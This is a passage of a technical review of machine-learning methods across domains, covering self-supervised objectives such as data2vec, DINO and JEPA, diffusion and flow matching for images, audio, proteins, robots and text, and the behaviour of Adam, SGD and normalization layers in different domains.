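| Tokens | Patches of 16 by 16 pixels | Vectors 20 milliseconds apart | Word pieces |
| Masking | 60%, in blocks | About 49%, in runs | 15%, individually |
| Test | ImageNet accuracy | Word error rate with 10 minutes of labelled speech | Average GLUE score (language understanding) |
| data2vec | 84.2 | 12.3 | 82.7 |
| Specialised method | 84.0 (MaskFeat) | 15.3 (HuBERT) | 82.5 (RoBERTa) |

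These results are for the smaller of two model sizes. Speech has the clearest improvement, but it disappears when labelled data are plentiful. With 960 hours of transcribed speech, the larger data2vec had an error rate of 3.7 per cent, against 3.6 for wav2vec 2.0. The margin on text is probably too small to count as an improvement. On images, a method that trained a separate network to create targets scored 84.5, slightly above data2vec. One objective can therefore roughly match specialised ones, which is a strong result for a method that doesn't predict words, pixels or sound units.

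However, much of the specialisation remained outside the objective. Baevski and colleagues took the input layers and masking patterns from earlier work in each domain, and used different values of K and versions of the regression loss. Speech also needed a different way of rescaling the targets, because its neighbouring vectors are so similar that collapse is more likely.

A faster version also shows how hard it is to compare efficiency gains between domains. Baevski, Babu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Self-supervised Learning with Contextualized Target Representations for Vision, Speech and Language*, reused each teacher output for several masked copies of the same example and, like He and colleagues, kept hidden tokens out of the main network. The resulting data2vec 2.0 matched a masked autoencoder on images 16.4 times faster, wav2vec 2.0 on speech 10.6 times faster and RoBERTa on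 text twice as fast. Compared with the original data2vec, the speedups were only 2.9, 3.8 and 2.5. Most of the difference between domains therefore came from the choice of baseline. (These figures count training time instead of FLOP.)

### Why a low loss is not enough

Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, showed that the features most useful for reconstructing an image can be the least useful for recognising it. They split small photographs into components ranked by how much of the variation in pixel values each explains. A classifier trained on the top components, which explained 90 per cent of the variation, reached 45 per cent accuracy, while one trained on the bottom components, which explained only 20 per cent, reached 55 per cent. Broad areas of colour account for most of the pixel error, and the details that identify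 an object may account for very little of it.

Two networks reconstructed images with the same loss, but one had extra training with class labels. Their accuracy at classifying ten kinds of object ranged from 50 to almost 90 per cent, so reconstruction loss alone could not have shown which network was more useful.

The type of corruption matters too. Balestriero and LeCun proved for linear models that adding Gaussian noise to the input doesn't make the representations better for classification, whereas masking can. The best mask shape and size varied between datasets, so even a good prediction task needs adjusting to the data.

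Matching representations, rather than reconstructing the input, helps most when the input contains a lot of irrelevant variation. *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) analysed linear versions of both approaches. Matching representations was preferable when irrelevant features were strong, but reconstruction was preferable when they were weak because it depended less on choosing the right alterations to the input. The paper's image experiments supported this analysis. Going from mild to severe corruption cut the accuracy of a masked autoencoder, which reconstructs the input, by an average of 25.1 per cent, and that of DINO, which matches representations, by 10.5 per cent.

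In text, a higher loss can accompany better representations. When Wettig and colleagues raised the masking rate from 15 to 40 per cent, perplexity, a measure of the model's uncertainty about each hidden word, rose from 17.7 to 69.4, but results after fine-tuning improved. At 80 per cent, perplexity was 1,141, yet the model kept about 95 per cent of its downstream performance. These perplexities come from tasks of different difficulty, so they can't be used to rank the models. Likewise, in proteins, a lower loss doesn't always bring better predictions of how mutations affect function.

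JEPA losses are harder still to interpret, because the targets change during training. *OmniRAS* (2026), a study of surgical video, warns that the loss can fall even when the representations don't improve, so researchers have to test them on real tasks.

### Vision, speech and text in 2025 and 2026

Representation matching is the leading method for training general-purpose vision models without labels. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 7 billion parameters. *UltraBench 2* (2026) reports that it was trained on 1.689 billion images. With its weights frozen, the network beat specialised, fine-tuned systems at detecting objects and labelling every pixel of an image.

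In long training runs of DINO models with more than about 300 million parameters, the vectors for individual image patches became less useful. To counter this, Siméoni and colleagues added Gram anchoring, which keeps the similarity between every pair of patches close to its value from an earlier stage of training. The method may not help all models equally. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) tested a variant that made patches easier to match between views in a medium-sized model, but not consistently in a larger one.

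DINO also depends on what the photographs show. Two crops of a picture with one main object usually show the same thing, but two crops of a street scene may not. *Position* (2026) reports that DINO models got worse when researchers enlarged the training set with more general images of this kind.

Pixel prediction has caught up on some tasks. In *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) improved the masked autoencoder by hiding larger blocks, deepening the decoder and training on 2 billion web images. The largest version of their model, Pixio, has 5.4 billion parameters, but they mainly tested a distilled version with 631 million, a smaller network trained to imitate a larger one. When estimating distances in indoor photographs, the distilled Pixio had an error of 0.268, compared with 0.320 for a distilled DINOv3 model with 841 million parameters.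 Pixio did worse than DINOv3 on one test with driving scenes, which Yang and colleagues attribute to having fewer driving images in the training data. Estimating distance depends on fine detail that a classifier can ignore, so which training objective works better depends partly on the task.

For video, JEPAs do not have to predict every unpredictable detail, such as smoke or reflections. *World Models* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2 trained on more than a million hours of internet video and scored 77.3 per cent on a test of recognising motions. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports that after further training on 62 hours of robot video, the model could plan how to grasp and move objects in new surroundings. Its successor, V-JEPA 2.1, also makes predictions at the visible positions to improve the vectors for individual patches.

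Next-token prediction also works on images if the model predicts vectors instead of tokens. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Embedding Prediction Makes Strong Vision Learners*, trained a transformer to predict the vector for each patch from the patches before it. After fine-tuning, two sizes of model scored 83.8 and 85.3 per cent on ImageNet, compared with 83.6 and 85.9 for the original masked autoencoders.

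Researchers are still combining objectives in other domains. *Predict and Reconstruct* (2026) adds JEPA-style prediction to BERT's masked prediction for text. *From Objectives to Applications* (2026), a survey of audio, describes some objectives that depend on local sound patterns and others that depend on the whole recording or on matching sound with video. Predicting missing parts is useful in many domains, but it is not a universal objective. DINO is mainly trained to match two views of an image, and methods that do predict missing parts still need a domain-specific choice of what to hide and what to predict.

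## How did diffusion models move from images to audio, video, proteins and robot control?

A diffusion model, like a masked autoencoder, learns to repair damaged data. It learns to remove random noise so that it can generate new examples. The method first produced high-quality images in 2020, and within four years researchers were using it for sound, video, protein structures and robot movements. They kept the loss almost unchanged but often had to redesign the noise or the network. Text was harder because words are discrete, so noise can't change them by small amounts.

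### How diffusion works

*Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) set out the standard version. Let x₀ be a training example and ε a vector of random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The noisy version at step t is

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε.

The constant ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, so the final x_t is almost pure noise. Training repeats four operations:

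1. Pick an example, a random step t and some noise ε.
2. Compute x_t with the formula above.
3. Give x_t and t to a network, ε_θ, which predicts the noise.
4. Update the network to reduce the loss, L = ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖².

To generate an example, the model starts from pure noise and works backwards through the steps:

x_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) · [x_t − (1 − α_t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)] + σ_t z.

Here α_t is ᾱ_t/ᾱ_{t−1}, z is fresh random noise and σ_t sets its size. The last step adds none.

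Suppose the data are single numbers, half of them +1 and half −1. A network trained with squared error to predict the number directly would output 0, which never occurs in the data. A diffusion model instead predicts the noise ε in a noisy value x_t. At a step where ᾱ_t = 0.36, x₀ = 1 and ε = 0.5 give x_t = 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.0. The same x_t could also have come from x₀ = −1 and ε = 2. Noise of 2 is much rarer than noise of 0.5, so +1 has a probability of 87 per cent, and the best prediction of the noise is 0.87 × 0.5 + 0.13 × 2 ≈ 0.70, which gives an estimate of 0.73 for x₀. One sampling step with α_t = 0.9 moves the value to 0.96 before fresh noise is added, and the best estimate of x₀ is then 0.77. As the noise shrinks, the estimate settles on +1 or −1, depending on the random numbers used. Over many runs, each comes up about half the time.

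Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps and a mainly convolutional network. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, their model scored 3.17 on FID, which measures the statistical distance between generated and real images (lower is better). The best comparable score they listed was 3.26, from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains one network to fool another. The simple loss was important, since training on the exact bound on the likelihood instead gave an FID of 13.51.

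Ho and colleagues' diffusion model was worse at assigning probabilities to real images than a transformer that predicts pixels in sequence. It needed up to 3.75 bits per colour value, compared with 2.80 for the transformer. They found that most of their model's bits described details too small for people to see, so the weakness did little harm in images.

### Guidance and flow matching

People usually want a picture of something in particular, so the network also receives a condition c, such as a label. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a single network both with and without the condition by randomly removing it. At each sampling step they combined the two predictions:

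ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε_θ(x_t, c) − w · ε_θ(x_t).

If the two predictions are 0.7 and 0.4 and w is 2, the result is 1.3, so the formula exaggerates the difference that the condition makes. A larger w gives better individual images but less variety, and each step needs two predictions instead of one. An earlier method needed a separate classifier trained on noisy images. The newer formula contains nothing specific to images, and *Survey of Video Diffusion Models* (2025) describes it as a way to control video models too.

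Flow matching is a close relative of diffusion. It draws a straight line from noise ε to a training example x:

x_t = t·x + (1 − t)·ε, with t running from 0 to 1.

A point on this line moves at the constant velocity x − ε, so the network u_θ learns to predict that velocity:

L = ‖u_θ(x_t, t) − (x − ε)‖².

If ε = −0.5 and x = 1, the velocity is 1.5 and the halfway point is 0.25. To generate an example, the model starts from noise and follows the predicted velocity in small steps. Lines between different pairs cross, and the network can only learn the average velocity at each point. The model's path is therefore usually curved, and one big step would miss the target.

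*Flow Matching Guide and Code* (Lipman, Havasi and colleagues, 2024) treats diffusion as part of the same family as flow matching, but with a different path from noise to data. *Generative Predictive Control* (2025), which applies flow matching to robots, notes that the two are equivalent under some technical conditions. Flow matching needs no fresh noise during sampling, which makes the path easier to compute.

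### Sound

A second of recorded speech is a list of 16,000 or more numbers. *DiffWave* (Kong, Ping and colleagues, 2020) adds noise by randomly changing each one. The loss is the same as for images, but the network uses convolutions adapted from WaveNet, a model that generates sound one number at a time. These convolutions skip over numbers at growing intervals to cover a longer stretch of sound. In WaveNet they use only earlier numbers, but DiffWave's also use later ones, because a diffusion model works on the whole recording at once. Using only earlier numbers gave worse sound.

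Kong and colleagues first tested DiffWave on turning spectrograms (charts of how much of each pitch is present over time) into speech. They trained on about 24 hours of speech from one speaker. Listeners rated DiffWave 4.44 out of 5, WaveNet 4.43 and real recordings 4.52, so the two models were effectively equal.

DiffWave had a clear advantage in generating spoken digits without a spectrogram to guide it. It scored 3.39, compared with 2.03 for a GAN, 1.43 for WaveNet and 3.72 for real recordings. One likely reason is that each denoising step spreads information further, so the model can keep a whole word consistent even though 30 layers of these convolutions cover only 0.38 seconds of sound in one pass. Other audio systems apply diffusion to the spectrogram, which can be about 200 times shorter than the waveform, and use a second network to generate the waveform.

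### Video

For video, the noise affects every pixel of every frame, or every value in a compressed version of the clip. Unlike an image model, a video model has to pass information between frames, because objects would flicker and change shape if it removed the noise from each frame separately.

Video diffusion used the same kind of noise as image diffusion, but it needed a different network and much more computation. A clip of 120 frames with 196 patches each has 23,520 tokens, so full attention would need about 553 million scores per operation. Early video diffusion models reduced this to about 7.4 million by splitting attention into two steps. Each patch attended first to patches in the same frame, then to patches at the same position in other frames. Many later models instead use full attention on heavily compressed video.

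### Proteins

Proteins needed a new kind of noise. RFdiffusion, a protein design system from the University of Washington, represents each amino acid in the backbone by a position and an orientation. Gaussian noise works for positions because they are ordinary coordinates. But orientations are rotations, and adding random numbers to a rotation matrix generally produces a matrix that isn't a rotation. RFdiffusion instead applies small random rotations until every orientation is equally likely. Lipman and colleagues describe a version of flow matching for curved spaces, such as the space of rotations, which researchers have also used for proteins.

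RFdiffusion is a fine-tuned version of the structure predictor RoseTTAFold, so it combines method transfer with transfer learning. It generates a protein backbone, and a separate network then proposes an amino acid sequence that should fold into it. Laboratory tests confirmed that some designs bind to their intended targets.

AlphaFold 3 makes its predictions with a diffusion module, which replaced the part of AlphaFold 2 that placed amino acids in space. The module adds noise to the coordinates of individual atoms and has no built-in rotational symmetry. Because it works with atoms, it can also handle DNA and small molecules, which have no amino acids. When the noise is low, the network has to learn local chemistry, such as bond lengths, and when it is high, the overall shape. However, a generative model can invent ordered structures for parts of a protein that have no fixed shape. Training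 AlphaFold 3 on predictions from AlphaFold 2 as well reduced this problem, because AlphaFold 2 tends to predict loose ribbons in those regions.

### Robot actions

A robot pushing a block can often go around it on the left or on the right. A model that averages demonstrations of the two routes drives straight into the block. In *Diffusion Policy*, Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) added noise to sequences of future movements and trained a network to remove it, given the camera images.

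"Diffusion Policy" adapted diffusion models to robot control in several ways. The model takes images as input and generates only the robot's movements, so the image network runs just once per plan. The model plans a sequence of movements, carries out some of them and plans again. Carrying out eight movements before replanning worked best on most tasks, because fewer made the robot indecisive and more made it slow to react. The paper also replaced batch normalization in the image network, because it works badly with the running average of weights that diffusion models commonly use.

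On 15 tasks from four benchmarks, Diffusion Policy improved success rates by an average of 46.9 per cent over the best earlier methods. Results depended on the choice of network. In a task that involved pushing two blocks into two squares, a diffusion model with a transformer succeeded 94 per cent of the time, one with convolutions 11 per cent, and the best earlier method 71 per cent. Chi and colleagues still recommend trying convolutions first, because the transformer needed more tuning.

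In one test, a real robot had to push a T-shaped block onto a target and then move its arm away. After training on 136 demonstrations, Diffusion Policy succeeded in 95 per cent of trials, compared with 20 and 0 per cent for two earlier methods. The gap may be larger than usual because the demonstrations included pauses, which researchers often remove. The earlier methods tended to copy the pauses and get stuck.

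π0, released by the company Physical Intelligence in 2024, combined this approach with a pretrained vision-language model. Its action expert generates the movements with flow matching.

### Why it travelled well, and what it costs

Pixels, sound waves, atom positions and joint movements are all continuous, so a slightly noisy version is close to the original and a network can remove the noise gradually. These tasks also tend to have many valid outputs for one input, and ordinary regression fails in such cases. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models in Six Simple Steps* (Turner, Diaconu et al., 2024) also lists materials and weather forecasting among the successes, and both fit this description.

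The loss is also unusually easy to work with. It is a regression on noise that the training program added, so the right answer is always known. A GAN has to keep two networks in balance. One of the methods that Chi and colleagues compared with theirs has to estimate a sum over all possible actions, and its success rate swung up and down during training. Diffusion avoids both problems, and its best settings were mostly the same across robot tasks. It also works with almost any network whose output has the same shape as its input, so each field could keep the kind of network it already used.

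The main drawback of diffusion models is that generating one example takes many passes through the network, and much of the later work has gone into reducing that number. DiffWave trained with 200 steps, but with a revised noise schedule it could generate speech in six, with a rating of 4.42. It was still slower than the fastest competing methods. Diffusion Policy trained with 100 steps, but a sampling method from image research let it use ten on the robot, which took 0.1 seconds.

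### Text is the hard case

Tokens are labels. Token 501 isn't slightly less than token 502, so adding 0.3 to it means nothing. Most diffusion language models therefore use masking as their noise. At noise level t, between 0 and 1, each token has probability t of being hidden. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained a transformer called LLaDA with the loss

L = −(1/t) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x_t), summed over the hidden tokens.

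This is BERT's objective with two changes. The share of hidden tokens varies randomly from 0 to 100 per cent, and the factor 1/t gives each hidden token more weight when few are hidden. Together these changes make the average loss an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of the text, so the model can generate text starting with every token hidden.

LLaDA starts with an answer made entirely of masks. It predicts all the tokens at once, keeps those it gave the highest probability, masks the rest again and repeats. Using fewer steps is faster but makes errors more likely, because the model chooses the tokens within a step independently. For example, it could write "New Angeles" where either "New York" or "Los Angeles" would fit.

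LLaDA has 8 billion parameters and trained on 2.3 trillion tokens. It scored 65.9 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 49.8 on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. Meta's LLaMA3 8B scored 65.4 and 57.6. LLaMA3 had trained on 15 trillion tokens, but the two datasets differed in unknown ways, so the comparison is weak evidence about efficiency. Nie, Min and colleagues (2026) described an improved version in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*. It trained on 12 trillion tokens, and its base model averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks, against 63.3 for Qwen2.5 7B, a conventional model from 2024. After instruction tuning, it scored 67.1 against Qwen's 77.1. Nie and colleagues attribute most of that gap to reinforcement learning, which only Qwen had received. They also cite evidence that diffusion gains more than next-token prediction from repeated data.

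### The 2026 scaling comparison

*Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues, 2026) compares autoregressive models, which predict the next token, with three kinds of diffusion model: ordinary masked models, Duo and Eso-LM. All were trained using similar transformers, the same data and the same optimizer settings. Duo replaces tokens with random ones instead of masks, so it can correct a token more than once, whereas a masked model normally keeps each token it has filled in. Eso-LM restricts attention so that it can store and reuse earlier results. Ordinary masked models can't, because each token they fill in affects the calculations for all the others.

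Researchers trained models of various sizes at each of five compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP, to find the lowest loss at each budget. Loss fell with compute at a similar rate for all four methods, but the diffusion models needed many times more compute to reach the same loss. The researchers then trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 2.1 trillion tokens.

| | Autoregressive | Masked | Duo | Eso-LM |
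|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for equal loss | 1 | 14 | 23 | 32 |
| Accuracy on easy science questions (ARC-e) | 72.7 | 50.5 | 53.4 | 46.0 |
| Accuracy on physical common sense (PIQA) | 78.1 | 62.2 | 62.7 | 55.6 |
| Accuracy on school mathematics (GSM8K), after fine-tuning | 62.9 | 58.8 | 65.8 | 33.4 |

Measured by loss, next-token prediction has a compute-equivalent gain of about 14 over masked diffusion. The true figure may be lower, since the diffusion losses are upper bounds. Loss was also a poor guide to how the diffusion models compared on mathematics. Duo needed more compute than the masked model to reach the same loss but did better at mathematics. That result doesn't show a speed advantage, because every model generated its answers one token at a time.

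These results are hard to reconcile with those for LLaDA, whose developers reported that it matched their own autoregressive models on six tasks at up to 10²³ FLOP. The 1.7-billion-parameter models used about 2 × 10²² FLOP, well within that range, and the autoregressive one was clearly better on all six multiple-choice benchmarks. The choice of tasks explains part of the disagreement, since LLaDA also lagged on PIQA. The scoring method probably explains little, because accuracy rose by only 0.6 to 2.3 points when Nie and colleagues switched to a scoring rule designed for diffusion models.

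The main argument for using diffusion to generate text is speed. Sahoo and colleagues found that autoregressive models wrote the best text at up to 200 tokens per second on one chip, while Duo or Eso-LM was better at higher speeds. Developers have kept scaling text diffusion up, reaching 100 billion parameters in *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025). In October 2026, Inception released a commercial diffusion model that generates over 1,000 tokens per second, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Inception's Mercury 3*. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* reports that the model beats GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 on a range of benchmarks, at four to eight times their speed. OpenAI and Anthropic optimised those two models for speed, so diffusion is now competitive in that part of the market but hasn't displaced next-token prediction in the strongest models.

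## Do Adam, normalization and training settings work in every domain?

Diffusion models, language models and image classifiers have different losses, but researchers train most of them with Adam or a close variant and use normalization layers. Adam works in nearly every domain, although on some image tasks an older optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), does as well or better. Normalization needed more changes, because the version that worked for images did badly on text and in reinforcement learning.

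### SGD and Adam

SGD is the basic update rule, using the gradient g_t from a random batch of examples at step t to change the parameters θ:

θ_t = θ_{t−1} − η g_t.

Most researchers add momentum, which replaces g_t with a running average of past gradients. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, added a second running average, of the squared gradient. For each parameter separately, Adam computes

m_t = β₁ m_{t−1} + (1 − β₁) g_t
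v_t = β₂ v_{t−1} + (1 − β₂) g_t²
m̂_t = m_t / (1 − β₁ᵗ), v̂_t = v_t / (1 − β₂ᵗ)
θ_t = θ_{t−1} − η m̂_t / (√v̂_t + ε).

The third line corrects for both averages starting at zero. The default settings are η = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. AdamW also shrinks the weights slightly at every step.

Suppose two parameters have gradients of 10 and 0.01 at the first step. With a learning rate of 0.001, SGD moves them by 0.01 and 0.00001, but Adam moves both by about 0.001 because it divides each gradient by its own typical size.

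In Kingma and Ba's experiments, Adam's advantage over SGD with momentum already seemed to depend on the domain. The two methods learned at similar speeds on images of handwritten digits, but Adam was much faster on film reviews. Kingma and Ba represented each review using a list of 10,000 words, most of which did not appear in it.

### Rare words or uneven curvature?

In text, the k-th most common word has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k, so rare words together make up a large share of the data. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) trained a small GPT-2 model and sorted the tokens by frequency into ten groups, each making up a tenth of the data. SGD made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while Adam made progress on all ten.

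A simplified model shows why. Let class k make up a fraction π_k of the data, and give it one parameter w_k with the loss ½w_k². After t steps of gradient descent on the average loss,

w_k = (1 − ηπ_k)ᵗ × its starting value.

Suppose one class makes up half the data and another makes up one example in 2,000. With a learning rate of η = 2, gradient descent reduces the common class's error to 0 in one step, but the rare class still has 37 per cent of its original error after 1,000 steps. A much larger η would make the common class unstable. Adam's steps depend mostly on the sign of the gradient, so the class frequency π_k has little effect on them.

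Kunstner and colleagues then created the same problem in images. They took ten classes of handwritten digits, with about 5,000 images each, and added about 10,000 new classes of five images each by copying digits and putting a barcode in the corner. Gradient descent learned the original digits but made almost no progress on the rare classes, which made up half the data. Adam improved on both. The gap also appeared when every step used the whole dataset, so small batches that happen to miss the rare classes can't be the cause.

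Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Why Transformers Need Adam*, looked for the cause in the architecture by studying the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues describe how sharply the loss curves in different directions. Only a small learning rate is stable in directions where the loss curves sharply, but that rate makes very slow progress in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

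For whole networks, the eigenvalues looked similar in transformers and convolutional networks. But in transformers they varied greatly between blocks of parameters, such as the queries, the keys and the token embeddings. On a measure of how much the blocks differ, two convolutional networks scored about 0.1, BERT 53, GPT-2 83 and a Vision Transformer 286. SGD uses one learning rate for all the blocks, while Adam adjusts the step for each parameter. SGD also fell behind Adam on MLP-Mixer, an image network without attention whose blocks differ too. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026), a later account of this theory, acknowledges that the researchers had not verified that blocks interact as weakly in convolutional networks as in the other networks.

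The two explanations predict different results for a Vision Transformer on ordinary ImageNet, where the classes are balanced but the blocks differ. Kunstner and colleagues found that SGD and Adam performed similarly there, but Zhang, Chen and colleagues found SGD much worse. Tuning may explain the disagreement, since the second group used a standard momentum for SGD, and later studies suggest that SGD needs a much higher one.

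### A comparison across four domains

Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, tuned the learning rate and momentum of both optimizers on text, images, DNA and molecules. Neither explanation held everywhere:

- **DNA:** The model had only five tokens, almost equally common, yet SGD's final loss was about 11 per cent higher than Adam's. Adam's advantage therefore doesn't require rare classes.
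- **Molecules:** The task was to predict a number, so there were no classes at all. SGD's error was about 20 per cent higher.
- **Text:** Replacing attention with a kind of convolution left SGD about 10 per cent behind, compared with 8 per cent for the transformer.
- **Images:** A Vision Transformer reached a loss about 12 per cent lower with SGD, even though its blocks differ.

Both explanations still seem partly right. Training a language model's output layer with Adam and the rest with SGD shrank the gap between SGD and Adam by 69 per cent. The output layer has separate weights for every token, so this result fits the explanation based on rare words.

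Zhang, Islamov and colleagues also changed a ResNet-50 step by step into something like ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that copies design choices from transformers. They trained each version for one pass over the same images.

| Network | SGD's final loss compared with Adam's |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 13.0% lower |
| with layer normalization | 7.3% lower |
| and a smoother activation function (GELU) | 0.5% higher |
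| and a separate filter for each channel | 11.9% higher |
| ConvNeXt | 15.5% higher |

Borrowing the transformer's design made a convolutional network perform better with the transformer's usual optimizer. How well an optimizer works in a new domain can therefore depend on whether other methods have already been adopted there.

Batch size had the most consistent effect. With a fixed amount of data, SGD tended to do better with small batches and Adam with large ones, and Adam needed the largest batches to pull ahead on image models. But Adam did better at every batch size on DNA, and SGD did better with ResNet-50 even at a batch size of 65,536. One proposed reason is that larger batches leave fewer steps. SGD's early progress depends mainly on the number of steps, while methods based on the gradient's sign also benefit from the less noisy gradients of a large batch.

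*Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) reports that even SGD without momentum becomes competitive at very small batch sizes. Such batches are inconvenient when training is spread over many chips, so part of Adam's advantage in language comes from the larger batches people use to train large models. These comparisons mostly measure training loss, and the optimizers could rank differently on new data.

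### From batch to layer normalization

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, rescaled each feature inside a network using its mean μ and variance σ² over the current batch:

x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε), y = a x̂ + b,

where the network learns a and b. In a convolutional network, the averages also cover every position in the image, because the same filter applies everywhere. A batch of 32 images with 14 by 14 positions gives 6,272 values for each average. The method let an image classifier reach the same accuracy in 14 times fewer steps. After training, the network uses stored averages, so that its output for one image doesn't depend on the others in the batch.

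Sentences vary in length, which causes two problems if batch normalization keeps separate averages for each position. *Batch Normalized Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) notes that shorter sequences in a batch need padding, so later positions have fewer real values to average. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, noted that a sequence longer than any in the training data would have no stored averages for its last positions. A third problem is that batch statistics for text fluctuate widely throughout a transformer's training, as Shen, Yao and colleagues (2020) found in *PowerNorm*.

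Layer normalization instead takes the mean and variance over the entries of a single vector, so it works the same way for any batch size and any length. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, simplified it further by no longer subtracting the mean:

RMSNorm(x) = x / √(mean of the squared entries), times a learned scale.

The vector (1, 2, 3, 6) has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.87, so layer normalization gives (−1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60). Its root mean square is 3.54, so RMSNorm gives (0.28, 0.57, 0.85, 1.70). The two methods give the same result when a vector's mean is zero.

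RMSNorm performed about as well as layer normalization in Zhang and Sennrich's tests and cut running time by 7 to 64 per cent, depending on the model. Modern language models such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen use RMSNorm, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). However, *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) warns that RMSNorm can make activations vary more between layers because it leaves the mean unconstrained.

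In early tests by Ba and colleagues, layer normalization worked less well than batch normalization in convolutional networks for images. They suggested this was because units near the edge of an image are rarely active, so averaging them with the rest of the layer makes little sense. ConvNeXt, a later convolutional network, used layer normalization successfully after several other changes to the design.

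### Normalization in reinforcement learning

Many reinforcement learning systems train a value network, Q, to estimate future reward. Its training targets come partly from its own estimates:

target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′), taken over the possible next actions a′,

where r is the immediate reward, s′ the next state and γ a discount between 0 and 1. As the system learns, it behaves differently and encounters new states. Batch normalization's stored averages can then be out of date when the network computes its targets.

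Palenicek, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested batch normalization on 26 Atari games. When they added it with stored averages to a method called C51, the average score during training fell to 48 per cent of the unnormalized version's. When they computed the targets with averages from the current batch instead, the score rose to 154 per cent of the unnormalized version's, which was also higher than with layer normalization. In a second method, PQN, they used current-batch averages to choose actions as well, and batch normalization went from failing badly to a final score of 4.59, compared with 4.14 for layer normalization.

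*CrossQ* (2019) had also made batch normalization work in simulated robot control, by processing old and current actions in one batch so they shared the same averages. At least some of the earlier failures therefore came from a procedure designed for fixed datasets, which researchers could fix without abandoning batch normalization.

Larger networks are a separate problem. In reinforcement learning, extra parameters often bring no improvement, because the network overfits to early data and then adapts poorly. Several studies found that layer normalization helps:

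- *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (2024) describes it as essential for enlarging the value network in simulated control.
- In *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned RL Algorithms and Research* (2024), it allowed the largest networks to keep learning after the ordinary version had stopped improving.
- *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025) combines it with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and a smooth activation function to train very deep networks.

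Normalization also causes the effective learning rate to fall as the weights grow. If the weights before a normalization layer double in size, the layer's output stays the same, but an update of a given size changes the weights' direction only about half as much. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) showed in *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning* that this can reduce the effective learning rate almost to zero while the system still has more to learn. Their solution is to keep the weights the same size by rescaling them during training.

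*Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used a similar idea in a system called SimbaV2, which scales both the weights and the internal vectors to length 1. SimbaV2 averaged a score of 0.892 across 57 control tasks, compared with 0.780 for its predecessor Simba, which used layer normalization. On five hard humanoid tasks, Simba stopped improving as its value network grew from 0.3 to 17.8 million parameters, while SimbaV2 kept improving. SimbaV2 also changed the loss and rescaled the rewards, but a version with only those changes did not benefit from more updates per step of experience, so the normalization seems to matter.

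How much normalization helps depends on the task. *FastDSAC* (2026) reports that removing layer normalization hurt performance badly on humanoid tasks with 61 action dimensions but did little harm on tasks with fewer than 30. In *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a value network failed almost completely at inserting a peg without normalization but worked well with either of two kinds.

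### Transformers without normalization

*Transformers without Normalization* (2025) replaced normalization layers with a simple function called Dynamic Tanh and tested it on vision, language, speech and DNA:

DyT(x) = a · tanh(αx) + b,

where α, a and b are learned. The function needs no averages. With α = 0.5, it turns an input of 1 into 0.46 and an input of 100 into almost exactly 1 (before a and b apply), so it leaves small values roughly in proportion and limits large ones. The idea came from the observation that layer normalization in trained transformers often has a similar S-shaped effect.

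Two sizes of the speech model wav2vec 2.0 had losses of 1.95 and 1.91 with Dynamic Tanh, compared with 1.95 and 1.92 with layer normalization. Two DNA models had accuracies of 85.2 and 86.9 per cent with both Dynamic Tanh and normalization. Researchers had to change very little to use Dynamic Tanh in these domains, but it only roughly matched the existing method, which is a weak reason to switch.

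*Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) searched for a better function and chose Derf(x) = erf(αx + s), where erf is another S-shaped curve and s is a learned shift. Derf outperformed layer normalization, RMSNorm and Dynamic Tanh on image recognition, image generation, speech and DNA. The improvement came mainly from better generalization rather than a closer fit to the training data, so training loss alone would have been a poor measure of it.

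### Muon and Shampoo-type optimizers

Adam treats each parameter separately, while Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix. Muon keeps a running average of the gradient, M, with singular value decomposition M = UΣVᵀ, where Σ contains the strength of the update in each direction. It replaces M with approximately UVᵀ, which makes every strength about 1, even if two directions started with strengths of 10 and 0.1.

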